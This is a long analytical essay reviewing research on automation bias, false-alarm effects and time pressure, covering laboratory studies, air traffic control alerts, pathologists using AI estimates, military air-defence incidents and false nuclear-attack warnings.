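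*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a task in which engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, a master alarm came on, and the student had to work out which of nine possible faults had occurred and order the right repair. Each reading was hidden until the student clicked on it, which opened it for ten seconds, so the computer could log every reading the student opened. Two to four readings were enough to identify most faults. The hardest ones also required the student to change something in the system and watch the effect.

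In the first experiment, 14 students worked without help and 42 had an aid that named the fault. All had trained for four and a half hours and passed a test on the faults. The experimenters warned the aided students to check each diagnosis. The aid was right 18 times in a row, then gave a wrong diagnosis, although the alarm was correct because there was a real fault. Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43 per cent) ordered the wrong repair, while one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault.

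Seven of the 18 had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened them all, so they had looked at proof that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because they had noticed that something did not fit. The students who accepted the diagnosis spent the same time as usual.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had skipped at least one necessary reading. Four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was much lower. The last student knew all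 the contradictory readings, followed the aid anyway, and could not clearly say why. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

So only one of the 11 weighed the evidence and decided the machine was right. Manzey and colleagues compare the four who looked but didn't register what they saw to people who miss an object they are looking straight at. These students still did the checks they had learnt, but had stopped paying attention to the results. Bainbridge had warned of the same thing in plant operators who write instrument readings in a log without taking them in.

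That interpretation rests on very few people, and some doubt remains because the students described the readings after they had acted. Some may have read the nitrogen flow correctly and then misremembered it to match their decision, much as the pilots "remembered" signs of fire. The viewing times in the first experiment make inattention more likely, because a student who had noticed the contradiction would probably have paused over it.

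The second experiment also tested part of the attentional model. Half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of those 44 accepted its later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The early failure also seemed to have a lasting effect on the students who saw it. Their stated trust in the aid slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they continued to open 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent in the other group.

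The model also predicts that people gradually become careless, but the students showed no sign of this. They were no more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. However, the longer session lasted only two hours, and habits at work form over months or years.

Students also checked less thoroughly when the check was harder. In the first experiment, those with an aid completed about 98 per cent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91 per cent for the hardest. The shortfall on the hardest faults was greatest among students whose aid would also carry out the repair once they confirmed its diagnosis. They accepted diagnoses in about 21 seconds, against 28 for the other aided groups, yet were no more likely than those groups to accept the wrong one. But Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on aircraft icing in which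 pilots given wrong information did worse when the aid also recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. In both cases, the feel of the aircraft contradicted the aid.

### How large is the effect?

The results vary a great deal from one experiment to another.

| Experiment | Error | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Skitka | Obeyed a false directive | 65% | None possible without an aid |
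| Students, Skitka | Missed an event the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% without an aid |
| Pilots, Aviation Today | Shut down an engine on a false fire message | Virtually all | No group without the message |
| Students, Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | Accepted a wrong diagnosis | 43% | 7% misdiagnosed the fault without an aid |
| Students, Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | Accepted a wrong diagnosis | 20% if they had never seen the aid fail | 5% if they had |

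Results differ even between similar tasks in the same laboratory. Manzey's group ran two earlier studies with the life-support simulation, and 21 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis in one and 75 per cent in the other.

In a 2012 review of 74 studies, Kate Goddard and colleagues estimated that wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. That is much smaller than the sixfold difference in Manzey's first experiment, but much of the gap can come from how hard the task is without help. If people working alone make the wrong decision in 40 cases out of 100, a rise of 26 per cent takes them to about 50. Even if they accepted every piece of wrong advice, the risk could rise by at most 150 per cent. If they almost never err alone, as with Skitka's gauges, a few extra mistakes can multiply the risk. A relative figure from one kind of work is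 therefore a poor guide to another, and the number of additional errors per 100 pieces of wrong advice is a better measure.

Nearly all of the alerts in these experiments were true, which is not the case in most warning systems. Where the danger is rare and most alerts are false, operators have much less reason to make a habit of obeying them.

### Is it really a bias?

Calling these errors a bias assumes that someone knows the right amount of reliance. Critics point out that an aid that is right 94 times in 100 is worth following. Experimenters plant a few failures and then count what people do on those occasions. This method can make almost any sensible habit look like a bias, just as studying only the days when a train was cancelled would make it look foolish to trust the timetable.

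The totals from Skitka's experiment give this objection some support. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students with the aid averaged 83.0 correct responses, against 71.9 for students without it. Over all 100 events, the averages were 88.7 and 83.7, although the arithmetic implies that the unaided group was credited with six correct responses for false directives it never received. The aid therefore added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events and caused about 6 errors on the other 12, where students missed events or followed false directives. If all errors are equally serious, the students were better off with the aid. They would have been worse off if the errors it caused were, on average, more than about 1.8 times as serious as the ones it prevented.

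A comparison with unaided students shows whether the aid was worth having, but not whether the aided students used it well. They could clearly have done better by checking each directive against the gauge or the map, which was on the same screen and which they knew to be accurate. Under the rule that Schuler tested, when 94 per cent of directives are correct, checking them is worthwhile if the burden of a check is less than 6 per cent of the harm from a needless action. For students who believed that only 82 per cent were correct, the limit was 18 per cent. In a real cockpit, a glance at a gauge would usually meet that test. In the laboratory, a wrong button press had no consequences for the students, so it may have been reasonable not to check.

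This defence is less convincing for the pilots. They did not meet their own standard from the questionnaire, which required further signs of fire before shutting down an engine. Ignoring a real fire would usually be much worse than losing an engine for no reason, and a simulator carries no risk, but the pilots had five other signs to consult. By their standard, the absence of those signs should have changed their decision.

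The dispute is easier to settle if we separate failing to look for contrary evidence from acting against evidence already in hand. Failing to look can be reasonable, depending on how reliable the aid is, how much effort a check takes and how much harm an error would do. Saving effort can't justify ignoring evidence that the operator has already gathered and understood, which happened in one of the 11 errors in Manzey's second experiment. The four students who checked but didn't take in what they saw are harder to classify. Most of the failures in these experiments came from paying too little attention, which may or may not have been a reasonable way to save effort, and very few came from bad judgement about facts the person had taken in.

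Skipping checks to save effort can be sensible, but only if operators know how reliable the aid is, and they can't find that out once they stop checking. In the life-support simulation, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so students soon discovered their mistake. But a crew that shuts down an engine because of a false fire warning then sees no fire, just as they would if they had put out a real one. Until a mechanic inspects the engine, they may count the false alert as another success for the system.

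## Why do people ignore alerts that are right?

The aids in those experiments were usually right, so people got used to obeying them. But many real warning systems give mostly false alarms, and their operators can get used to responding late or not at all. A true alert sounds the same as the earlier false ones, so it may get the same response. This is called the cry-wolf effect, a name Schuler traces to work Breznitz published in 1984.

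### Responding as often as alarms are true

In laboratory studies, people often respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, so if 70 per cent are true, they respond to about 70 per cent. Psychologists call this probability matching, and Schuler cites a 1995 paper by Bliss and colleagues as one source. Just under 10 per cent of the participants in that study instead used an all-or-nothing rule, ignoring every alarm from a system that was right 25 per cent of the time and responding to every alarm from one that was right 75 per cent.

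Matching can lead to much larger losses than responding to every alert. Suppose the staff in the gas detector example respond to a random 9 per cent of their 1,098 alerts, because 9 per cent are true. They evacuate for about 9 of the 99 real leaks and miss the other 90. If a missed leak is 100 times as bad as a needless evacuation (M = 100F), they lose about 9,000F from missed leaks and 90F from needless evacuations. If they evacuated at every alert, they would lose 999F.

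Matching, or responding to alarms at the rate they are true, is a poor policy even when a needless response and a missed danger are equally bad. If 75 of 100 alarms are true, someone who always responds makes 25 errors. Someone who responds to a random 75 makes about 19 needless responses and misses about 19 real dangers, for a total of about 38 errors. When all alarms look alike, every response has the same expected value, so the best policy is to respond either to all of them or to none. Responding to only some makes sense if the operator can tell which are more likely to be true.

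A group's average can also look like matching when no individual is doing it. If half of a group respond to every alarm and half to none, the group's average response rate is 50 per cent. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek found something close to this in the first of their four 2014 experiments. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task, and they could not check the alarms. Between 10 and 90 per cent of the alarms were true, depending on the group. Most participants gave the same response to at least 90 per cent of alarms. Some ignored nearly all alarms, but only in groups where half or fewer were true.

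In Schuler's pooled data from 12 articles, people followed an average of 44 per cent of alarms without checking them. They did not ignore all of the other 56 per cent, because they checked some of them. The share they followed without checking rose by about 7 percentage points for each 10-point rise in predictive value, the proportion of alarms that are correct. It would have risen by 10 points if people had matched it exactly to the predictive value.

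### Do false alarms do more harm than misses?

Meyer drew his distinction between compliance and reliance from an experiment in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001). Students in a simulated production plant used a warning light to help them classify what they saw. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment. People therefore do not always learn to ignore a bad warning system.

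If compliance and reliance were independent, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that preceded their 2007 journal article. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials, and the student then had at least 18 seconds to report the failure. One group worked without an aid, and the other three had an aid that announced failures. The researchers told students with a faulty aid which kind of error to expect.

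The table gives the results for the gauge. The last column shows d′, which measures how well people tell failures from safe trials and is zero for someone who is guessing. The percentages for the two faulty aids combine rates that the report gives separately.

| Aid | Alerts in 80 trials | Failures the students reported | Safe trials they reported as failures | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 |
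| Perfect | 40 true | 96% | 7% | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 true, 32 false | 93% | 30% | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 true | 96% | 18% | 2.61 |

The false alarms did more harm than the misses, but little of that harm came from students ignoring true alerts. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms still responded to 93 per cent of true alerts, overlooking about three failures each. They also followed 35 per cent of the false alarms, or about 11 each, so most of their errors were commission errors, even though they could have read the gauge themselves. As a group, students with either faulty aid were worse at judging the gauge than students with no aid.

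Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by students' tracking error with a joystick in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert. Students whose aid never missed a failure had no need to look at the gauge then. Yet the average error was 243 with the aid prone to false alarms, well above the level with the perfect aid. (The paper lists 98 for the group with no aid and 131 for the group with a perfect aid, but the two figures appear to be swapped.) The researchers concluded that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. The average error with the aid prone to misses was 182, and the difference between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant.

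These students may have had a good reason to look early. Their aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so they could expect to need the gauge within seconds. That explanation works less well for an earlier experiment with simulated drone flights, where the aid made only a few errors. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the pilots' eyes in that experiment, reported in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks, although the study was too small to settle the matter.

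Few aids make only one kind of error, so Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested aids that made both kinds in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, and before each image a red or green cue indicated whether to expect it. The students' response to red cues did not measurably change when the share of green cues that were correct fell from 95 to 75 per cent. When 90 per cent of green cues were correct, students relied on them if 95 per cent of red cues were also correct, but not if only 75 per cent were.

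These students saw a cue before every image and learnt after every answer whether they had been right, so false alarms and misses were equally visible. This counts against one proposed explanation for the asymmetry, that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, and stop relying on the absence of an alarm as soon as they lose confidence in the system. The students would have done better by obeying the cues. With the more accurate aids, their d′ was 2.05 in the first aided block and 2.39 in the second, while the cues alone would have given 3.03.

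Other results suggest that misses matter more. Schuler describes a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which compliance fell by about 25 per cent when the share of true alarms fell from 90 to 70 per cent. Reliance fell just as much when the share of correct silences fell only from 98 to 93 per cent. But the chance that an alarm was wrong tripled, from 10 to 30 per cent, and the chance that a silence was wrong rose by a similar factor, from 2 to 7 per cent. If people respond to proportional increases in error, there may be little asymmetry to explain. In Schuler's pooled data, compliance and reliance were about equally sensitive to errors.

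Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) generalise too far when they write that research on alerting systems has shown false alarms to be more of a problem than misses. The student pilots tested by Wickens and Colcombe tracked better with an aid prone to false alarms, even though they complied with it less. But in Colcombe's dissertation, more false alarms led to larger tracking errors and poorer memory. How false alarms affect other work seems to depend on how often the alerts interrupt it and how much attention people save when the system is silent.

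### Controllers who act before the alert

Air traffic control computers project the paths of aircraft and sound a conflict alert if two are about to come closer than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 of these alerts at five American facilities and found that 47 per cent were false. Contrary to expectation, controllers at facilities with higher false alert rates were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond late to them, and aircraft there were no more likely to come too close. With only five facilities to compare, the study could have missed a modest effect.

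Controllers often responded before the alert. An experienced controller watches the traffic continuously and may have seen the conflict developing, whereas a student in an experiment may have only the alarm to rely on. A controller who has already turned an aircraft to resolve the conflict can safely disregard a true alert about it.

Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, studied voice recordings and computer data for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Controllers did not respond to 62 per cent of conflict alerts in en-route airspace and 44 per cent nearer airports. When they did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67 per cent of the time. None of the ignored alerts led to an operational error, the agency's term for a controller letting aircraft get too close.

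Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, meaning that they were false or told the controller nothing useful. Some concerned military or training flights whose movements the controllers had agreed in advance. Others sounded while a controller was already talking to the pilot, or warned a controller about an aircraft that a colleague was handling. In en-route airspace, 31 per cent of conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for any response to have taken effect. An alert can therefore be correct by the computer's rules and still be unneeded, so counting every unanswered alert as neglect greatly overstates how common neglect is.

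The researchers found no errors in the study's full sample of 1,573 conflict alerts, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 500. The agency had commissioned the study because controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts in several recent incidents. The researchers also warned that frequent nuisance alerts could make controllers less responsive to real ones, but did not test this.

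Slow responses are also hard to interpret. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, describe controllers who deliberately delay acting on an alert until they have more information. In an experiment that recorded only response times, this delay would look like a cry-wolf effect.

### When people can check

Later experiments by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, which Schuler also describes, help explain why controllers and students differ. In the second experiment, participants could check whether an alarm was true, so they no longer had to choose one response to every alarm. They ignored far fewer alarms than participants in the first experiment, and fewer of them treated all alarms alike. The improvement remained in the third experiment, where checking took more effort.

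Bliss found a similar pattern in 2003, when he compared participants from seven studies. Those who could not check individual alarms were much more likely to respond to all of them. Some participants ignored every alarm, but only when half or fewer of the alarms were true.

Schuler suspects that the benefit of checking is smaller than it looks, because Manzey's group classified people by their behaviour over a whole session. Someone who followed every alarm at first and ignored them all later would count as having a mixed strategy, even though they used a fixed rule at each stage. This objection does not explain why participants ignored fewer alarms overall.

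In Schuler's small pool of data on checking, people checked an average of 59 per cent of alarms. But checking competes with other work. When Manzey's group made the second task more demanding in their fourth experiment, participants again ignored alarms. A controller who normally sees a conflict before the alert might rely on the alert more during a busy spell, when there is least time to look. Response rates averaged over all hours would not show this change.

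### Is it an error to ignore an alarm that is nearly always false?

*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports an extreme case from the upper airspace of West Africa, where a control system produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts who reviewed the alerts judged 313 to be false, so a controller who dismissed every one would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time.

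Some argue that this controller has learnt correctly from experience and that the system is at fault. Moving aircraft at every alert would mean 313 needless manoeuvres, each of which could create a new conflict. Others point out that being right about most alerts doesn't reduce the harm of missing the two true ones. By the reasoning in the gas detector example, moving aircraft without checking is worthwhile only if missing a real conflict is more than about 157 times as harmful as a needless manoeuvre.

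The calculation changes if the controller can check the radar before deciding. If the check reliably shows whether the conflict is real, it is worthwhile when missing a conflict would do more than about 158 times as much harm as checking. Checking usually takes seconds, and a missed conflict could lead to a collision. So although a controller can be right not to act on such an alert, dismissing it without looking is much harder to defend.

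Even this estimate assumes that the alert is the controller's only warning. If controllers had already noticed nine in ten of the real conflicts, only about 1 alert in 1,600 would be for a conflict they had missed. Looking would then be worthwhile only if missing a conflict was at least about 1,600 times as harmful as looking. That may still be true when traffic is light, but a controller with another urgent conflict may be right to resolve that one first.

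None of this justifies disabling the alarm. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe an accident investigation which found that someone at a control facility had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. IFATCA (2024), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reports that nuisance alerts have led some air traffic service providers to switch off their safety systems completely. Controllers who dismiss one alert can still check the next one, but if someone has silenced the system, they have no alert to check even when the danger is real.

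## What does time pressure do to the decision?

Checking an alert helps only if the operator can finish before the danger arrives. The time available varies widely between kinds of work, and the laboratory tasks researchers use to study time pressure allow some of the least time.

| Task or event | Time available |
|---|---|
| A fast failure in a pressurised-water reactor | Seconds |
| One X-ray image of a bag, in laboratory experiments | 4.5 to 10 seconds |
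| One tissue image, in an experiment with pathologists | 10 seconds |
| One traveller at passport control | 40 to 70 seconds |
| A patient whose lungs have stopped taking up oxygen | About 3 minutes |
| A slow failure in an industrial plant | Several minutes |

Both plant figures come from Bainbridge, and the oxygen figure comes from the WFSA tutorial. The passport figure is a reported target for handling a traveller from start to finish. It comes from *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, a study of people who compare faces with automated help. Air-defence crews can also have "very limited" time to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile, according to US Army guidance from 2002 quoted by CSET.

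Time pressure makes people's own judgement worse. The face-matching study reviews an experiment in which people were about 60 per cent accurate when they saw the faces for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90 per cent accurate when they had two seconds or no limit. It is less clear whether time pressure makes people rely more on a machine, or whether doing so would be a mistake.

### Experiments that disagree

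Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked participants to find targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more than those who had longer to evaluate its advice. This greater dependence improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Rice's group had also linked time pressure to dependence in *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008).

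Time pressure can improve people's performance when they work with a highly reliable automated aid. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, explain this with an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller. When operators had plenty of time, they tended to ignore the aid, which Parasuraman and Riley call disuse, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure they tended to comply, and did as well as the aid or better. In Tunstall and Rice's own experiment, time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find.

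Manzey, who led the life-support experiments, got different results with Tobias Rieger (Rieger and Manzey, 2022). They gave participants either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image of a bag. Some participants worked alone, while others had an aid of high or low reliability. The shorter limit did not improve overall performance in either experiment. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid did by itself, even with the shorter limit.

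Another experiment from the same laboratory recorded how people searched under time pressure. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices used a mouse to uncover each X-ray image a piece at a time. One group had 5 seconds per image and the other 10. For half of the 240 images, an aid indicated whether the bag contained a gun or a knife, and it was right 85 per cent of the time.

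The group with 5 seconds was correct on 84 per cent of images, and the group with 10 seconds on 90 per cent. Missed weapons accounted for most of the difference. When a bag contained no weapon, hurried participants stopped searching sooner, so they declared bags safe on less evidence. The aid did not help, as participants were right 86 per cent of the time with it and 88 per cent without it. Those in a hurry relied on it no more than the others.

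Rieger and colleagues think participants were sensible not to depend on the aid too much, because they were more accurate without it. That is convincing for the group with 10 seconds, but less so for the group with 5. On a measure of discrimination similar to d′, the aid scored 2.59, while participants scored 2.81 with 10 seconds and 1.96 with 5. The shorter limit made participants worse judges than the aid, when they would otherwise have been slightly better, so they had good reason to give its advice more weight.

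Depending more on the aid under time pressure is therefore not always a bias. A shorter deadline lowers the person's accuracy but not the aid's. If the aid is good, a hurried person should follow it more often than someone with time to look. This argument is weaker for real warning systems, because most of their alerts may be false, whereas half of the bags in the experiment contained a weapon.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

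*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who do the task for a living. Twenty-five were pathologists, two were pathologists in training and one was another member of laboratory staff. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images of breast and bowel tissue. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If the estimate is too high, the test may miss a mutation that would have affected treatment.

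The participants first judged all 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images and no time limit for the rest. The AI system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. These were real errors from a working system, which the researchers had trained on only one of the three image collections in the test.

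The AI system improved the estimates on average. Without it, participants' estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points with no time limit and 15.3 with a 10-second limit. With it, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. The time limit seemed to increase errors less when participants had the system's help, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI help, the participant switched from the side they had chosen two weeks earlier to the AI system's side. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases, but in the other 38 the participant had apparently given up a correct first judgement because of wrong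 advice.

Those 38 cases are about 7 per cent of all assessments with AI help. But the total includes many assessments where this error could not have happened, because the AI system was right or the participant's first judgement was already wrong. When their first judgement was correct and the AI advice was wrong, participants must have overturned that judgement more than 7 per cent of the time.

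This happened equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. The countdown may have made the errors larger, since the final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without. However, the errors varied widely and each condition had only 19 cases, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also measured how far participants moved towards the AI system's estimate, from 0 (keeping their first estimate) to 1 (adopting the system's). The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. The score fell by about 0.06 with each step up the four bands of experience, about as much as the countdown raised it.

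No group judged the images twice without AI help, which weakens these results. People often give a different answer when they repeat a difficult estimate two weeks later, and a small change can move an estimate from 24 to 26 per cent. Some of the 38 reversals and 29 corrections might therefore have happened without the AI system. The reliance score also doesn't account for the direction of a change, so it can count a random change as partial reliance. If hurried estimates vary more, the score could rise under time pressure even if the advice had no more influence.

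The countdown was also artificial. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel time pressure from the number of samples waiting, rather than from a clock on each one. A pathologist with a long queue can spend an extra minute on a difficult case and make it up on an easy one, which the countdown did not allow.

### What could reconcile the results

Part of the disagreement may come from how long it takes to check the advice compared with doing the task alone. If an operator can accept advice at a glance but needs ten seconds to find a target unaided, a five-second limit favours accepting the advice. If the target is easy to see, the operator may find it as quickly as they could check the advice against the image, and a tight limit then gives them a reason to ignore the aid. Tunstall and Rice's result for easy targets fits this explanation. So do two of the reasons Rieger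 and colleagues suggest for their own result: their task was fairly easy, and their limits were milder than those in Rice's experiments. But the researchers varied the deadline or the difficulty of the search, not the time needed to check the advice, so this explanation is an inference.

Whether the advice comes before or after the person's own inspection also seems to matter. In Rieger and Manzey's first experiment, participants saw the advice before they inspected the bag, and the shorter time limit reduced performance with or without the aid. In the second, the advice came after their inspection, and the shorter limit reduced performance only for people working without the aid. Someone who has already inspected the bag can compare the advice with their own opinion, while someone who sees the advice first has to search with that answer in mind. The later advice may also have given participants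 an extra moment to reconsider.

The pathologists made their independent judgements in the first round. In the second round, two weeks later, they saw the AI system's estimate while they looked at the image, a setup closer to Rieger and Manzey's first experiment. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. But that study's main findings concern performance, which can get worse under time pressure whether people rely on an aid more, less or just as much.

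A designer can delay advice about a bag or a tissue sample until the person has made a first judgement. This is harder with an emergency alert, which usually exists because nobody has noticed the problem yet. An operator who was watching the instruments might already have a view, as experienced air traffic controllers often do, but one who was busy with something else starts from the alert.

*Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) suggests that people under pressure have less mental capacity left to decide whether to rely on an aid, and so fall back on intuition. Intuition may favour the machine or oppose it, and the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues hints that expectations may help determine which, because they affected accuracy as well as speed when time was short. In each half of the session, 70 per cent of the weapons were in the same quarter of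 the image. Participants with 5 seconds and those with 10 both found weapons faster when they were in the usual place. Those with 10 seconds found them equally often there and elsewhere, while those with 5 seconds did better in the usual place by 4.8 percentage points.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

Air defence gives two well-known examples of decisions under such pressure. The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at those it identifies as threats. A person has to order each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires at any target that meets set criteria unless a person stops it. CSET describes two incidents during the 2003 Iraq war in which Patriot units misclassified allied aircraft and shot them down, killing three people.

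In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance and concluded that several human and technical failures had combined to cause the deaths. It criticised the Army's operating methods and the system's protocols, displays and software as badly suited to the mission. The board also reported that the Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster. The Army's 2002 guidance had made that mode the default.

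Yet in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved the attack on a misidentified target. Critics said the training relied on rote drills and gave crews too little practice in judgement. Patriot had also earned a good reputation in the 1991 Gulf War. One assessment that CSET quotes describes crews as "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

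The crews deferred to a wrong classification, but this was a commission error in the strict sense only if they had evidence against it. The board's criticism of the displays suggests that such evidence may have been hard to find. In that case, much of the responsibility lies with the people who designed the displays and chose the default mode, because they had decided long beforehand how to trade accuracy for speed.

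A wrong classification can also create the time pressure. A crew that believes a ballistic missile is approaching has to decide almost at once, but a crew that sees an unidentified aircraft may have time to ask other units about it. If the system labels an aircraft as a missile, the crew may therefore think it has to act before it can discover the mistake.

### USS Vincennes in 1988

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job at sea and has comparable automatic modes, but the Navy puts more weight on human decisions. Several trained sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do this by hand even in an automatic mode. USS Vincennes was one of the first ships to carry Aegis. In 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, it shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people.

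According to CSET, later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly and had identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The crew instead reported a descending military aircraft, which seemed to justify firing. At the time, the ship was also fighting Iranian vessels. Intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier.

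The crew therefore had good reason to think an attack was likely and to be suspicious of a contact they could not identify. In the terms of Bayes' rule, their prior odds of danger were high. But that did not justify reporting a falling altitude when the data showed a rising one. The aircraft's climb was evidence against an attack, and the crew counted it as evidence for one. Their mistake resembles that of the students in Manzey's experiment who looked at a low nitrogen flow and reported a normal one. The students' expectation came from the machine's diagnosis, while the crew's probably came from the battle around them.

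In a 1991 training document, the Navy turned such an expectation into a rule. It warned crews that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction, and advised them to get as many air units as possible to the contact. If time was short and they could not get the correct response, they had to assume that the contact was an enemy. This rule protects the ship from a real attacker, but shooting down an airliner by mistake can kill more people than failing to stop an attack on the ship. In the terms of the gas detector example, F may then be greater than M, in which case a crew should fire only if the probability of attack is above 50 per cent.

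The Patriot and Vincennes cases suggest that haste strengthens whatever a crew already expects. The Patriot crews expected the system to be right and followed it when it was wrong, while the Vincennes crew expected an attack and misread correct data. Two accidents can't establish this by themselves, because the crews were also afraid and confused, and there is no matching record of calmer crews. The luggage experiment gives some independent support, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two time limits, and only those with less time were less accurate when a weapon was not in the usual place. If the pattern is real, training crews to distrust the machine might have helped the Patriot crews but given the Vincennes crew another reason to disregard the correct data.

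## What do the false warnings of nuclear attack show?

People who argue about overriding machines often cite five false warnings of nuclear attack, three in the United States, one in the Soviet Union and one in Russia. Each time, a warning system reported what looked like an attack, and people soon concluded that there was none. Many writers infer that a person must always assess a warning before any launch. In most of these cases, though, people had other data to compare with the alert, so those who designed the system to supply that data deserve part of the credit.

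### How American officers check a warning

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, assesses missile warnings from a command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how it did this at the time. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Other things in the atmosphere or on the ground can give off similar heat, and falling debris from an old rocket can look like a missile on radar, but a single cause rarely produces both false signals.

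Officers therefore look for two different kinds of sensor to agree before they treat an attack as confirmed. The designers built in this cross-check, which the military calls dual phenomenology. It takes time because radars detect missiles launched from Soviet territory several minutes after satellites do. Those missiles take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines may take less.

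Officers evaluated the data in a series of conferences, each at a higher level. A missile display conference linked the duty officers at four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon, the Pentagon's backup site, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one when the senators reported.

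Officers held 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. They also held 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Over the 18 months, they averaged about seven routine conferences a day and evaluated a possible threat about every four days. None was an attack. They held only four threat assessment conferences in the same period, or five according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a study by the congressional audit office, GAO.

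One of the four concerned real missiles. In March 1980, Soviet forces launched several from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the conference call about the launch within a minute and described it in a memo, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). The call ended after five minutes, once the officers had established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. Two kinds of sensor could have agreed that these missiles existed, but the officers still had to work out where they were going.

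### Moonrise at Thule, 1960

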